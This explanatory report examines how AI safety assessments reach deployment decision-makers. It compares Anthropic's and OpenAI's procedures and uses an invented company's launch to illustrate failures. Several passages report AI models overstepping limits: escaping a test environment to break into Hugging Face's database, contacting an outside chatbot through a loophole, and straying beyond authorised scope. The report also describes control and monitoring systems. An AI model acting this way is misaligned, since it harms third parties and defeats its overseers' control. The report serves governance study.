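# How safety assessments reach the executive who authorises an AI deployment

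## What a deployment decision is and who takes it

A deployment decision is a company's decision to make an AI system available to the public, selected customers or its own staff. Before taking it, companies that build the most capable systems, known as frontier models, have specialists test the model and write a safety assessment, an analysis of what harm the system could do, how likely that harm is and how well the safeguards work. The launch then needs approval from an authorising executive, who takes the deployment decision. That executive has rarely run any of the tests, and so knows only what other people have reported about them.

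The harms at issue can be very large. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous AI capabilities, concerns events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It mainly covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework was on the way.

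### Public release, limited release and internal deployment

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. The definition needs to be wide because releases vary in how much access they give. In a public release, a company may keep the model on its own machines and let anyone send it requests through a website or an API (an interface for other people's software). Or it may publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. These are very different commitments for the executive, because the company can shut off an API on the day it discovers a fault but cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

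In a limited release, the company chooses who gets access. OpenAI lists identity checks, usage caps and gradually expanding the user group among its possible safeguards, so limited release is a natural middle option when the findings are worrying but don't justify withholding the model. Changing the terms on which customers use an existing model can also amount to a new deployment decision. If customers are newly allowed to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on their own data, they may remove the behaviour that made it look safe, and the old assessment will no longer describe the model they are using.

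Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff or systems, usually comes before public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will use the most advanced future systems they develop internally before anyone else has them. At that stage, outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem. When a public model has problems, users complain and companies often fix them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no equivalent pressure on internal use, even though internal choices shape the models the public later gets.

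Using a model internally is a deployment decision in its own right, because a model can harm outsiders before it is released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models without their usual guardrails, one of them unreleased, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were being tested at the time, so the incident is weaker evidence about everyday internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. A single model can therefore be the subject of several decisions, and an assessment good enough for one may be no use for another.

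### Why the person who decides did not run the tests

Part of the reason is division of labour. Few chief executives could do any of the testing themselves, and none could do all of it. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes biologists, and testing whether it could break into a hardened network takes professional penetration testers.

The decision also depends on things the testers do not study. Someone has to weigh the danger against the model's possible benefits, the effects of a delay and what competitors are about to release. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Claude's developer, Anthropic, requires the company to explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. A tester who specialises in pathogens has no particular authority on that question, and cannot change the budget or the launch date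 if the answer is no.

Someone responsible for a launch's success has an interest in a safety assessment that finds no problems, so it helps if someone else does the assessment. The large developers all separate the roles in some way. At OpenAI, a group of staff makes recommendations and the chief executive or their designee decides. At Anthropic, subject experts draft the analysis, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. At Google DeepMind, corporate councils approve the response once a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025).

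The drawback of separating safety assessment from the authority to deploy is that the executive who makes the decision lacks the assessors' direct knowledge of the system, so someone has to report the findings to the executive.

### Five terms and an invented launch

Larkfield, an imaginary company, is about to release an imaginary model called Plover, which writes software and runs it on the customer's computers. The same skills can be used to attack computers, so Larkfield needs to know how much Plover would help an attacker. Its safety assessment is a forty-page study of whether Plover could enable a novice to break into a company's network.

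Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Larkfield has built a filter to block requests for help with break-ins, and the residual risk is the harm attackers could still do with the requests that get past it. Residual risk is almost never zero, so somebody has to decide whether to accept it. In that decision, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* takes account of the scale and probability of the harm, judged against the strength of the safeguards.

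A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It goes further than an assessment, which may reach any conclusion, including "we could not tell". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Larkfield's safety case might argue that Plover is safe enough for vetted customers because the filter stops most harmful requests, account limits prevent endless retries and monitors catch the rest. Test results would support each of the three claims. If one claim fails, a reader can see which parts of the argument fail with it.

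AI companies are only beginning to use safety cases. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an aspiration and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines do not cover deployment. They apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out. By November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, though a process with that name can be much less rigorous than a safety case in the nuclear industry.

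A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Plover's users could learn from Larkfield's system card how often testers got past the filter. The card is separate from the assessment, though the two are easy to confuse because the card is the part outsiders see. A company writes it for the public, and even a frank card does not prove that the executive read anything before approving the launch.

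Sign-off, finally, is a recorded approval by a named person, who accepts the residual risk by giving it. At Larkfield, the chief executive signs a page stating that he has approved Plover's release knowing that some attackers will get past the filter. If he only nodded at the end of a meeting, the release might still go ahead, but a year later nobody could establish who had accepted which risks.

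### From request to disclosure

When all goes well, Larkfield's assessment passes through eight steps.

1. Request. Six weeks before the planned public launch, the product manager asks the safety team whether Plover could help a novice break into a company's network. The question concerns the version that customers will get, with the filter on.
2. Analysis. Without the filter, Plover completes 11 of 20 simulated break-ins. Testers then try to get the same help past the filter and succeed in 4 attempts out of 100. A real attacker can try again, however. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 in a row all fail is 0.96 to the power of 50, or about 13 per cent, which leaves an 87 per cent chance that at least one gets through.
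3. Summary. The head of the safety team reduces forty pages to one. She gives both the 4 per cent and the 87 per cent, and advises against a public launch until Larkfield can limit repeated attempts.
4. Delivery. A week before the launch meeting she sends the page to the chief executive, with the full assessment attached.
5. Reading. The chief executive reads the page, looks up the passage on repeated attempts and telephones to ask how soon Larkfield would notice somebody making fifty of them. Nobody has measured that, she tells him.
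6. Decision. He postpones the public launch and approves a limited release to 300 customers whose identities Larkfield has checked.
7. Record. He signs a page that identifies the version of the assessment he read, the residual risk he accepts, his reasons, and the events that would cancel the approval.
8. Disclosure. Larkfield sends the full assessment to its board and publishes a system card with both figures on the day of the release.

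Real assessments follow this order less neatly, because reviewers send them back for more tests and executives form a view before the analysis is finished. The order still matters, because people at each step can work only with what they received from the previous one. If the summary had included only the fact that the filter stops 96 per cent of attempts, the chief executive would have had no reason to ask about the fifty that got through.

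Real deployment decisions, like Larkfield's, can fall between yes and no. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the company's highest threshold for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for the release rather than cancelling it. The company also undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification may no longer hold, which is similar to the list of cancelling events in Larkfield's record.

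### Four ways the path fails

Suppose the company releases Plover to everyone on the original date, and attackers use it to break into a hospital. The chief executive says he had no idea this could happen. He may be telling the truth, but it would still be unclear what had gone wrong.

Perhaps nobody requested the assessment. Larkfield's procedure might have applied only to new models, and Plover might have been released as an update to an old one. In that case the company has no finding, and circulating findings better would not have helped. It needed a rule that certain events trigger an assessment even if nobody requests one. OpenAI has a list of such events, which includes updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability, and leaves doubtful cases to its advisory group.

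Another possibility is that the assessment existed but nobody delivered it. The product manager, who stood to miss his launch date, might have kept it for "one more round of comments" until the date had passed. More testing would not solve this problem, because he could have withheld a longer report too. The obvious remedy is a separate reporting line that takes findings to the top without passing through the managers responsible for the launch. Partial delivery is a form of the same failure. If the page that arrived omitted the 87 per cent, the chief executive did not receive the finding.

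The executive may also have received the complete page and not read it, perhaps because it was item 14 in the papers for a meeting that started in an hour. A separate reporting line would then only have given him a second copy. He might be more likely to read the page if he had fewer pages and more time, had to answer the safety team in person at a meeting, or perhaps had to sign the page. A signature is the least certain of these remedies, because people can sign what they have not read.

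The chief executive would say the same thing in all three cases, so an investigator cannot tell from his account alone which one occurred, but documents sometimes show it. A missing request points to nobody having asked for an assessment, and a finished report with no record that it was sent points to somebody having held it back. If a report arrived but prompted no question or comment, that suggests but does not prove that it went unread. A company that keeps none of these records will have trouble choosing a remedy and may well pick the one that is easiest to announce.

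If the executive instead says that he read the page, understood the 87 per cent and released Plover anyway, then the path worked. He had the information and overruled the safety team. Whether he was wrong to do so is a separate question. He might have known that a rival's model already offered attackers the same help, or that hospitals were waiting for Plover to repair the flaws in their own software. The safety team might also have been too cautious, as specialists who get the blame for accidents and little credit for launches have some reason to be. OpenAI openly allows its leadership to reject the advisory group's recommendations and to decide without the group's participation. If the safety team's objection always prevailed, the team would be taking the deployment decision, and it would have to weigh the benefits, the delay and the competition itself.

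A serious objection is that the chief executive and his company gain from the launch while the hospital, which had no say, bears the loss. A clearer summary would not answer this objection, because it concerns power and incentives. Giving someone the authority to reverse his decision might. OpenAI's board has that authority, and Anthropic requires approval from its board and a separate trust when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Regulators and courts could play the same role from outside.

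An executive's decision to overrule the testers can fairly be called a legitimate judgement if the executive can state their finding in terms they would accept, has the authority to decide, gives reasons, and tells those who could reverse the decision in time for them to do so. The chief executive who released Plover knowing of the 87 per cent figure might meet these conditions, but one who had seen only the 96 per cent figure could not, even if he firmly believed he had weighed the risk, because he had not considered the risk his specialists found.

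## How the frontier AI companies say assessments reach the decision-maker

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on who writes a safety assessment, who reviews it and who decides whether to deploy. Under Anthropic's rules, two executives receive the whole assessment, along with colleagues' criticisms of it. Under OpenAI's rules, the assessment goes to a group of advisers, who send the company's leadership a recommendation. Anthropic's executives should therefore receive more of the evidence than OpenAI's, who rely more on their advisers' judgement of it.

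### Anthropic's Risk Report

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the fifth version in less than five months. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, an account of the dangers of Anthropic's models that the company promises to publish every three to six months. It covers every model the company has released to the public and some that only its staff use. Anthropic has to analyse the residual risk for each kind of threat, and it then judges the overall level of risk. The report goes through four steps.

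1. Drafting. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the report.
2. Comment. The company asks its staff to criticise the draft, and in particular to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. Approval. The report, the staff's comments and any comments from outsiders go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment and development plans.
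4. Notification. After approving the report, they promptly send their decision, the report and the staff's comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic briefs on risk.

The most useful feature of Anthropic's procedure is that the chief executive receives criticism of the report along with the report itself. Suppose one of Larkfield's testers thinks Plover's filter is weaker than the assessment claims, because the team had only two days to attack it. The authors disagree and leave the text unchanged. Her comment would still go to the chief executive, who could then ask about the two days.

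The policy doesn't settle some details that affect how well this works. Anthropic may use the comments to improve the report, which is sensible when a comment exposes an error. But the policy doesn't specify whether the executives receive the original comments or a digest. A digest would protect the tester less, especially if the report's authors wrote it, because they would be summarising criticism of their own work. The policy also leaves outsiders' comments off its list of what goes to the board and the Trust, so an outside biologist's objection could reach the chief executive and stop there. This may just be loose drafting, and the executives are free to pass the objection on.

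The Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee who carries out the policy. Since the report goes to both the officer and the chief executive for approval, it seems that either of them can block it. That would make the officer far more powerful than an adviser. However, the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and an employee who refuses to approve what the chief executive wants is in a difficult position whatever the rules are. Another drawback of making the officer a joint decision-maker is that someone who has approved a launch has a reason to defend the assessment behind it if doubts arise later.

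### When Anthropic's board and Trust must approve

The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have taken it. Their approval is required when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with other developers. Suppose Anthropic found that a model gave attackers substantial help, but that a rival's model already gave them nearly as much. The company might argue that withholding its own model would prevent little harm. Anthropic calls this kind of argument marginal risk analysis.

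Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This argument can be sound, but every developer can point to the others as a reason to carry on. If they all accept it, the industry may release models that no company would have thought acceptable on its own. It therefore seems reasonable to require approval from people who don't run the business.

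If the risk from AI across the industry is high and the comparison forms part of the justification, the Risk Report must include extra material on competitors, the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. The two executives can still approve that report alone. They need the board and the Trust only when the comparison plays a "major role", a phrase the policy does not define. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two executives, makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and so has a large say in whether their approval is enough.

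### A launch between two Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule, and a launch does not have to wait for one. Each report covers the models that are public on a chosen date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. For example, a report published on 1 January that covers models as of 2 December could omit a model released on 3 December. The next report might not appear until 1 July, almost seven months after that model's release.

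The policy partly fills this gap. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it deploys a new public model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, the company must publish its analysis within 30 days of recognising this. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve "relevant" deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments.

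The policy does not specify what the executives see at such a launch. The steps for comment, approval and notification apply to Risk Reports, and Anthropic doesn't extend them to the analyses it publishes between those reports. The officer might receive a full study with colleagues' objections attached, a draft of the system card or a two-page briefing, and any of these could satisfy the policy. The policy also doesn't say whether the chief executive has to approve the launch. Anthropic may well have stricter internal procedures, but a new model can launch without going through the most careful process the company has described in public.

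Reports written on a schedule may be more thorough than reports written for each release. According to the policy's change log, an early version required comprehensive tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. It now publishes Risk Reports less often than system cards and aims to make them more thorough. It expects the allowance of up to 30 days to help, because the authors need not add very recent developments at short notice. A company that releases a model every few weeks probably could not write such a report for each one. However, some of the most thorough analysis then arrives too late to inform the decision to deploy.

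Anthropic requires each Risk Report to discuss certain internal deployments that took place since the last one, including how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable in light of later information. This could be valuable, since an executive who expects a written review has a reason to decide carefully. The main weakness is that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have made the decision, also approve the report.

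### OpenAI's two reports and its advisory group

OpenAI's procedure is organised around individual launches and is set out in the *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin, it had concluded that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building. It is unclear whether a new version has appeared since. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach when it announced a separate document on its legal obligations in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who takes deployment decisions.

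The 2025 version sets out six steps.

1. Capabilities Report. Before deployment, the model goes through a set of automated tests. OpenAI has decided in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The results, with any observations that affect how to interpret them, go to the Safety Advisory Group.
2. Finding on capability. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a deeper study, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory work by outside evaluators.
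3. Safeguards Report. This describes the ways in which the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. It should also state any notable limitations of its own information.
4. Recommendation. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a more restricted release. It sends its recommendation to the company's leadership with the risks and its reasons.
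5. Decision. The leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and accepts any residual risk.
6. Oversight. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

OpenAI defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. The definition doesn't restrict who that person may be, so it could be the head of safety or a product executive whose own targets depend on the launch. OpenAI does not commit to publishing the name, so an outsider who learns that "leadership" approved a model can't tell from that whether the chief executive was involved.

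The leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew. Most executives choose their own advisers, but a member who wants another term has some reason to avoid displeasing the leadership. Under the framework, the group should keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk.

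A bigger difference from Anthropic is that OpenAI's written procedure sends the two reports to the advisory group, and only the group's conclusions, with its reasons and the applicable risks, to the person who decides. Suppose Larkfield adopted this procedure, and three of the seven members of its advisory group thought the company should not release Plover to the public. The chair can make any final decision the group needs, and could decide in favour of release. The chief executive would then receive a recommendation to go ahead, with reasons. He might never learn that three members had objected, because the framework does not require the group to report minority views. A conscientious chair would mention the objections anyway, and the chief executive could ask to read the reports.

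The advisory group has advantages. A chief executive who faces frequent launches cannot study two technical reports for each one. People who review every launch can compare a new model with earlier ones, notice when a familiar test has stopped being informative, and send back a weak report before it takes up an executive's time. The chief executive may also understand a clear recommendation from such a group better than a hundred-page Risk Report with another fifty pages of comments. OpenAI's arrangement could leave him better or worse informed, depending on how well the group explains its recommendation, and the framework requires little more than "rationale".

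OpenAI says it will document the relevant reports to the group and the group's decision and reasoning, in addition to its written justification for accepting a model's risks. But neither framework explicitly requires the leadership to record that it rejected the group's advice and why, which is the record an investigator would most want to see after an accident.

The 2025 framework has a more basic gap at Critical, OpenAI's highest level of danger. For models at that level, it requires a halt to further development until the company has specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the document before it had such a model. Constantin reported that OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. The company's *Path to Astra* announced in September that it had. Unless the rewrite or an internal document had filled the gap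 by then, the advisory group had no agreed standard for judging the company's most dangerous model.

### Who writes OpenAI's reports

The *Preparedness Framework* does not name the team that compiles the two reports. In a February 2025 statement on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that worked on identifying, forecasting and measuring dangerous capabilities, so that team seems the most likely to compile them.

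Whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team is disputed. In August 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described reports that OpenAI had broken up the team in a restructuring. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the claim to the Financial Times, which dated the change to July, and noted that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

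The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as disbanding a team, since a company can keep a team's name while moving many of its members elsewhere. An assessment's path depends on whom the assessors report to. If they work in a separate team, their manager can defend an unwelcome finding, but inside the groups that build the products, the finding may first have to get past a manager who wants the launch to go ahead. The published procedure is consistent with either arrangement, so OpenAI could have switched from one to the other without changing the framework.

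### What "may be reviewed" means

When OpenAI introduced the 2025 framework, it said without qualification that the advisory group reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation. The framework also makes the group responsible for reviewing the relevant reports for each deployment within its scope. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee.

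One reading is that the group's review has become optional. If so, that would be serious, because whoever decides whether to consult the group could avoid it exactly when it would object. Outsiders would also struggle to detect the change, since the group would still review some launches.

A more innocent reading is at least as plausible. The November post covers research and training as well as internal and external deployment, while the 2025 framework calls for the group's review mainly when a deployment could cross a danger threshold. OpenAI presumably makes many smaller safety determinations that never needed to go to the group, so "may" would be accurate for all of them taken together. A blog post is also a poor place to amend a policy, and whoever wrote this one might not have thought about the choice of verb.

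The wording of the 2025 text and the November post does not establish whether the group reviews every important launch. The rewritten framework could settle this if it states which determinations must go to the group and who decides in doubtful cases.

### How the procedures compare

Other large developers have published their own rules. Google DeepMind relies on its corporate councils. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft gave the final decision to executive officers or their delegates, who would receive the test results with a recommendation. In its own 2025 framework, Amazon had senior leaders review the safeguards of its most capable models before deciding on release. Meta left approval to a leadership team that could also demand more tests or safeguards. xAI planned to give each main area of risk an owner. These companies may have changed their procedures since. Because Microsoft allows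 delegates, the executive with the authority may not be the one who saw the evidence, as with OpenAI's designated person.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules are detailed enough to compare step by step.

| | Anthropic: Risk Report | Anthropic: launch between Risk Reports | OpenAI: launch under the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | The company's specialists | Not specified | Not specified |
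| Who reviews | Staff, and usually outsiders | Not specified | Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Responsible Scaling Officer approves; chief executive's role not specified | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Does dissent travel with the report? | Yes, staff comments go to the executives, the board and the Trust | Not specified | Not required |
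| Does the board act before or after? | After, unless a comparison with other developers plays a major role | Not specified | No fixed point; it can reverse a decision |
| Is approval recorded? | The executives send their decision to the board and the Trust; no signature required | Not specified | The group's reasoning and the case for accepting the risk are on record; no signature required |

OpenAI and Anthropic also treat the argument from competition differently. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Board approval is not one of the conditions. Anthropic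 sets no such minimum for its safeguards when it relies on the argument, but the board and the Trust must consent if the argument matters enough.

The companies also differ in who can change the procedure, which matters because executives who control it might remove a step that gets in their way. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and the leadership then decides, as it does for deployments. The leadership does not need the board's approval beforehand, though the board can reverse the decision.

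### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back, and gave this as an example of needing more time to meet its safety standards.

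Somebody at OpenAI tested the model and found a problem, and somebody with enough authority stopped the launch. The public record contains almost nothing about what happened in between. It does not show who wrote up the test results, whether they produced a Capabilities Report, whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, whether the chief executive or a designated person took the decision, or when the board's committee heard about it.

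Several accounts of what happened would fit these facts. The advisory group may have recommended against release and the leadership may have agreed, as the framework provides. The researchers may have gone straight to the chief executive, who decided before the group had met. The advisory group may also have been satisfied with the safeguards while the leadership was more cautious. The framework permits all of these, because the leadership can act without the group. Each would support a very different conclusion about whether the written route works.

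The timing makes the case even harder to interpret, because the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out while OpenAI had paused the training of its most capable models. The company had paused it because a model in training had used a loophole to contact an outside chatbot earlier in September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Executives would probably have listened then to a warning about another model going beyond its limits, however it reached them. An unwelcome finding in an ordinary week, about a danger not already in the newspapers, would test the procedure better.

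Even so, the case is some evidence in OpenAI's favour. The company gave up a planned launch after its own staff found a problem, so the finding must have gone beyond the testers. That is better evidence that at least one route was open than it is about the particular route, for which it is weak evidence.

The lack of detail partly follows from OpenAI's disclosure rules. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and the reasons for its decision when it makes a major deployment, but not when it withholds a model. Outsiders therefore learn more about launches that went ahead than about any that an assessment may have prevented. This makes the procedure hard to judge fairly, because the public record might look much the same whether OpenAI had quietly stopped several launches on its testers' advice or none.

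### What the written rules cannot show

An executive could comply with either company's procedure without understanding the assessment. Anthropic asks for a "final review" by the two executives, which presumably involves reading the report, but it does not ask them to show that they have read it. Neither company sets a minimum time for executives to consider the papers before deciding. Larkfield's chief executive had a week with his one-page summary, during which he telephoned the head of the safety team. If he had instead received a long report and a stack of comments the evening before the launch, he would have been much less likely to find the passage on repeated attempts.

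Companies sometimes report their own lapses. The web page where Anthropic (2026) records changes to its policy lists four lapses from the policy's first year. The company completed a set of evaluations three days late, and it replaced some of the specified tests of autonomy without first updating the policy. Some evaluations did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and those in one area were not designed to provide the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

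Anthropic deserves credit for these admissions, and the lapse in testing technique mattered because a weakly tested model can look safer than it is. The admissions also show which lapses a company is likely to find. It can identify a late test from its date and a missing technique from the results, but it may find no evidence that an executive skimmed a report or that a manager softened a paragraph before sending it on. Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, which covers procedure and not the substance of decisions. The reviewers could establish that a report reached the chief executive before he gave his approval, but probably not whether he understood its most important findings.

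A good procedure also cannot correct a mistake that nobody has noticed. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was running without monitoring. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. If so, the assessors probably made the same mistake, and an executive who read their full assessment would have made it too. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning for all models at least as capable as its Sol model. This monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent more computing. A fixed rule leaves less room for optimism about a particular model, but someone still has to judge how capable the model is.

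OpenAI has also begun to enforce some decisions with software. The Insider describes a system called Control Room, which gives every research task an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software that runs it must get permission from Control Room, which refuses if somebody has stopped the task. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds, and if Control Room breaks down, all requests to the models covered by this rule fail until it recovers. Any task in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions of its own, must also have an approved safety justification. The system makes it harder to ignore a decision to stop. It does much less to ensure that the person who approved the justification had thought about it, and it applies to research, where the pressure of a public launch date is less direct.

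Better evidence about practice may come from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta counted the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, and accused the company of an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the case goes far enough, OpenAI may have to hand over emails, meeting papers and drafts, which could show what its executives received before particular decisions and how they responded.

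The same month, OpenAI announced agreements with four independent evaluators, who will study its models and safeguards from inside the company. They should learn a good deal about how the models behave and how good OpenAI's tests are. According to ITPro, their access includes versions of the models, source code, data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with the responsible researchers and engineers. ITPro does not mention access to the papers that go to the leadership or discussions with the people who decide.

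## When an assessment is requested and when it is skipped

The procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI begin only after someone decides that a model needs an assessment. Companies use several triggers for that decision: a new model, a test result above a set threshold, a judgement that a model is much more capable than earlier ones, a new use for an existing model, or a scheduled date. All except the scheduled date require judgement, often by people working on the launch. A model can therefore reach users without an assessment even if nobody has hidden anything.

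### New models and new versions

The simplest rule would be to assess every new model, but it is hard to say what counts as new. A company may retrain a model on recent data, adjust its tone, or distil it (train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate it). If the specialists fully assessed every variant, they would spend much of their time on models that hardly differ. Some exemption for minor changes is therefore reasonable.

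OpenAI's 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release externally. It also includes updates, such as distilled models, that bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability. The Safety Advisory Group can settle doubtful cases, but only if the people who built the update recognise the doubt.

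Suppose Larkfield retrains Plover three months after its launch and calls the result Plover 1.1. The product manager regards this as maintenance because the price, customers and filter are the same, so he doesn't ask for the simulated break-ins to be repeated. He is acting in good faith, but without the test result he doesn't know that the test is needed. As a result, nobody learns that the new version completes 16 of the 20 break-ins instead of 11.

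### Capability thresholds

A company can't know that a model has crossed a capability threshold until it has measured the capability, so a threshold can prompt a thorough assessment only if a simpler test comes first. A launch can still get past OpenAI's automated tests if the company doesn't run them on that model variant, or if they don't cover the skill that has improved.

Some thresholds are too broad for a single score. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research, for example, can be met in two ways. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that AI progress speeds up dramatically, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic would have to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against both the rate it would otherwise expect and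 the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI. Experts could disagree about every part of this threshold.

Anthropic requires an outside review of its analysis when a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and the public version omits important information. The company decides whether a model has passed the threshold, but the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each find that the omissions are significant. The Trust can also request a review when neither condition holds. Sharing this power makes it harder for one reluctant official to prevent a review.

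### "Significantly more capable"

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of a new public model if the model is "significantly more capable", but it sets no numerical threshold for this. The Responsible Scaling Officer presumably decides difficult cases.

Anthropic compares the new model with those it has already analysed in public, which is better than comparing it with its immediate predecessor. If Anthropic treated a 20 per cent rise on some index as significant and each update was 5 per cent better than the last, no update would ever qualify when compared with its predecessor. But the third update would be 16 per cent better than the last model Anthropic had analysed, and the fourth 22 per cent better, so the fourth would need an analysis.

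Anthropic could avoid this because it counts a system card or any other public document as an earlier analysis. If it published two pages on the risks of every update, the point of comparison would move forward each month and the gap would never reach 20 per cent. The public would at least have those pages, but nobody would have to examine the combined effect of the updates until the next Risk Report.

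Capability is also a poor guide to the risk of some changes. If Larkfield switched off Plover's filter, the model would be considerably more dangerous but no more capable. For such changes, Anthropic separately promises either to keep the safeguards it has described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy departures from them, usually in the next report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Somebody should therefore consider the risk when the change happens, but readers outside the company may not hear about it for months.

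For models that only its staff use, Anthropic asks directly whether the risks are significantly greater. The rule covers only automated research and high-stakes misalignment, which is roughly the danger that an AI system with access to sensitive assets will sabotage the people relying on it. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis, counted from when it determines that the risks are significantly greater rather than from the first use, so there is no deadline if nobody considers the question. If staff start using a model on 1 March and the company makes its determination on 1 June, the deadline is 1 July.

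Anthropic sets one minimum, which is that the Risk Report must cover any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Colleagues can check how people are using a model more easily than they can compare its risks with another model's, though they may still disagree about what counts as "fully" autonomous. For example, a researcher who glances at the results once a day could claim that the work doesn't qualify.

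### Dates, new uses and partners

A fixed date is the hardest trigger to dispute because it needs no interpretation. It also catches changes that happen without a launch, such as customers gradually discovering that a model is good at something its developers never tested. The drawback is that a change may have to wait for the next date to be assessed, as when a model is released just after the cut-off for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

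Whether a new use requires an assessment is more open to dispute. OpenAI's framework covers significant changes in deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. The staff who plan the change will probably be the first to judge whether those reports still apply.

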